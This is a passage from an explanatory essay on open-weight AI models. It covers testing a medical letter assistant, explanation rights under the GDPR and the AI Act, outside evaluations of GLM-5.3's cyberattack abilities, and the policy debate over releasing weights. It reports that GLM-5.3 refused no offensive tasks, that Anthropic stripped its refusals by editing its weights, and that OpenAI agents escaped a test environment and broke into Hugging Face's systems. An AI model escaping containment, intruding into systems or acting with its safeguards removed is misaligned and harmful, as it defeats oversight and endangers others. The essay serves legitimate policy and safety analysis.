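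Test results are also more informative here. Suppose the hospital tries Heron on 3,000 of its own past letters, chosen at random, and finds no dangerous recommendation. By the 3/*n* rule, it can be 95% confident that the true rate for similar letters is below 0.1%, and next month's letters will probably resemble last month's. If the hospital handles 10,000 letters a year, a rate just below 0.1% would still mean about ten dangerous recommendations a year, so doctors still need to review the answers. The hospital can then use its logs to check whether errors are becoming more common, and it can switch the system off.

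This assurance holds only under the tested conditions. If the hospital opens a children's ward, the old letters no longer represent the new ones. Random testing could also miss a backdoor.

### Who owes a patient an explanation

European law places most duties to explain a decision on the organisation that makes it. Suppose an insurer runs a copy of Heron on Anna's medical letter and then raises her premium. Heron's developer has no record of the decision and may not know that the insurer exists.

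If software alone makes a decision with serious effects, the GDPR entitles the person affected to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a ruling of February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides what the person may see.

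The court suggested that it could be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. This suits open weights well, because the insurer can rerun Heron without the sentence about smoking and tell Anna how much lower her premium would have been. Attribution scores might not show this difference, for the reasons Bilodeau and colleagues proved, and Heron's own written reasons might leave out what affected the premium. But the insurer can rerun the decision only if it has kept the letter, the settings and the same version of the model.

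The GDPR right usually does not apply if an employee makes a genuine decision after reading Heron's output. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, people will be able to ask a deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers listed uses, including credit scoring, recruitment, health insurance pricing and emergency triage. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or basic rights.

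Neither right is likely to help Anna find out why Heron suggested a particular antibiotic to her doctor, because the doctor made the decision and choosing a drug is not on the Article 86 list. She would have to rely on medical law and the doctor's willingness to explain. Even where a right applies, it guarantees an answer from a responsible organisation, which may misunderstand how its model works.

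### Independent testers before and after release

Before release, an outside tester can examine only what the developer agrees to show. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods of OpenAI's gpt-oss study under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

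The review improved the study. METR made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had implemented eight, including five of the six most urgent; OpenAI counted nine. In the remaining urgent recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how the altered gpt-oss scored, but not which score would have stopped the release. METR was also not asked to judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

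Anyone can test an openly released model without permission, and several groups have examined GLM-5.3. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that the security firm Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different assessment. The US standards institute NIST, which houses CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

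Anthropic's tests showed a smaller gap. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on one benchmark, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) also reports that Anthropic weakened the model's refusals by editing its weights, and the altered copy could still do most ordinary tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it has an interest in these results, but anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3's weights.

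A tester can vouch for what one version did in stated tests. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang wants testers to state in advance what skills, money, organisation and time they assume an attacker has. Readers could then see, for example, that a model had resisted a lone novice for a week, and would not assume that it could resist a well-funded group for a year.

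### What the AI Act asks of open models

The AI Act exempts developers of some open general-purpose models from some of its duties. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, change and share the model, and must publish its weights along with information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

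| Duty of the model's developer | Closed model | Exempt open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
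| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate for training is six calculations per parameter per token. By that estimate, training the larger Olmo 3 model on six trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, or roughly a ninth of the threshold. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, so it would reach the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

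A developer can lose the exemption because of its licence conditions. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models exclude from it licences whose restrictions depend on the number of users. A licence like GLM-5.3's, which has an extra condition for the largest hosts, may not qualify either, even though the condition concerns security.

Someone who modifies an open model can legally become its provider, but only if the change is substantial. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used in the original training, and a clinic fine-tuning Heron would use far less. A company that builds a high-risk product on an open model must meet the duties for that product, whatever the model's licence.

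The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and require a developer to withdraw it. Withdrawing open weights would remove only the official download. Özcan and colleagues explain that a voluntary code of practice for the Act accounts for this by steering open developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. Regulators can therefore enforce careful preparation, at least by companies that do business in the EU, but they can't guarantee what happens to the copies. Tse and colleagues add that the law has not settled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open model to do harm.

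### The dispute over releasing powerful weights

Supporters of open release argue that restrictions often fail to stop the people they are meant to stop. If Heron's developer keeps its weights private, a criminal can download another model nearly as capable, while the hospital loses a system it could have run without sharing patients' letters. Özcan and colleagues, who favour limits on dangerous releases, concede that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too risky. Keeping weights closed also does not prevent every disaster. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

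Supporters also say that open models help defenders. In July 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA announced an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Tse and colleagues cite the announcement for the argument that defenders can adapt open models on their own machines and depend less on a few closed suppliers. Thinking Machines notes that the winners of a US government contest fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

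Some test results suggested that the danger was still small. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint American and British evaluation in July 2026 of Kimi K3, then one of the strongest open models. Kimi K3 failed to achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

That evidence was soon out of date, because GLM-5.3 came out the following month and, in Anthropic's tests, nearly matched a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general access. Anthropic argues that open weights make such abilities more dangerous because people can remove the safeguards and the developer has no accounts to watch or close. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would significantly speed up the growth of threats.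 Zhang adds that defenders have to protect against every flaw because an attacker needs only one that works.

Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, Z.AI and Thinking Machines build their business around open ones, and NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model. But the argument from irreversibility does not depend on trusting any of them, because a developer that delays can still release the model later, while a release cannot be undone. During a delay, however, defenders and hospitals go without the model.

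The effect of a delay depends on what other developers do. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in a month, a company that holds back its own gives defenders about a month. That could be valuable if software makers use the time to fix the flaws the model can find, but otherwise it would do very little. A longer delay would need agreement among developers in several countries, or laws that bind them. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when a model is too dangerous to publish.
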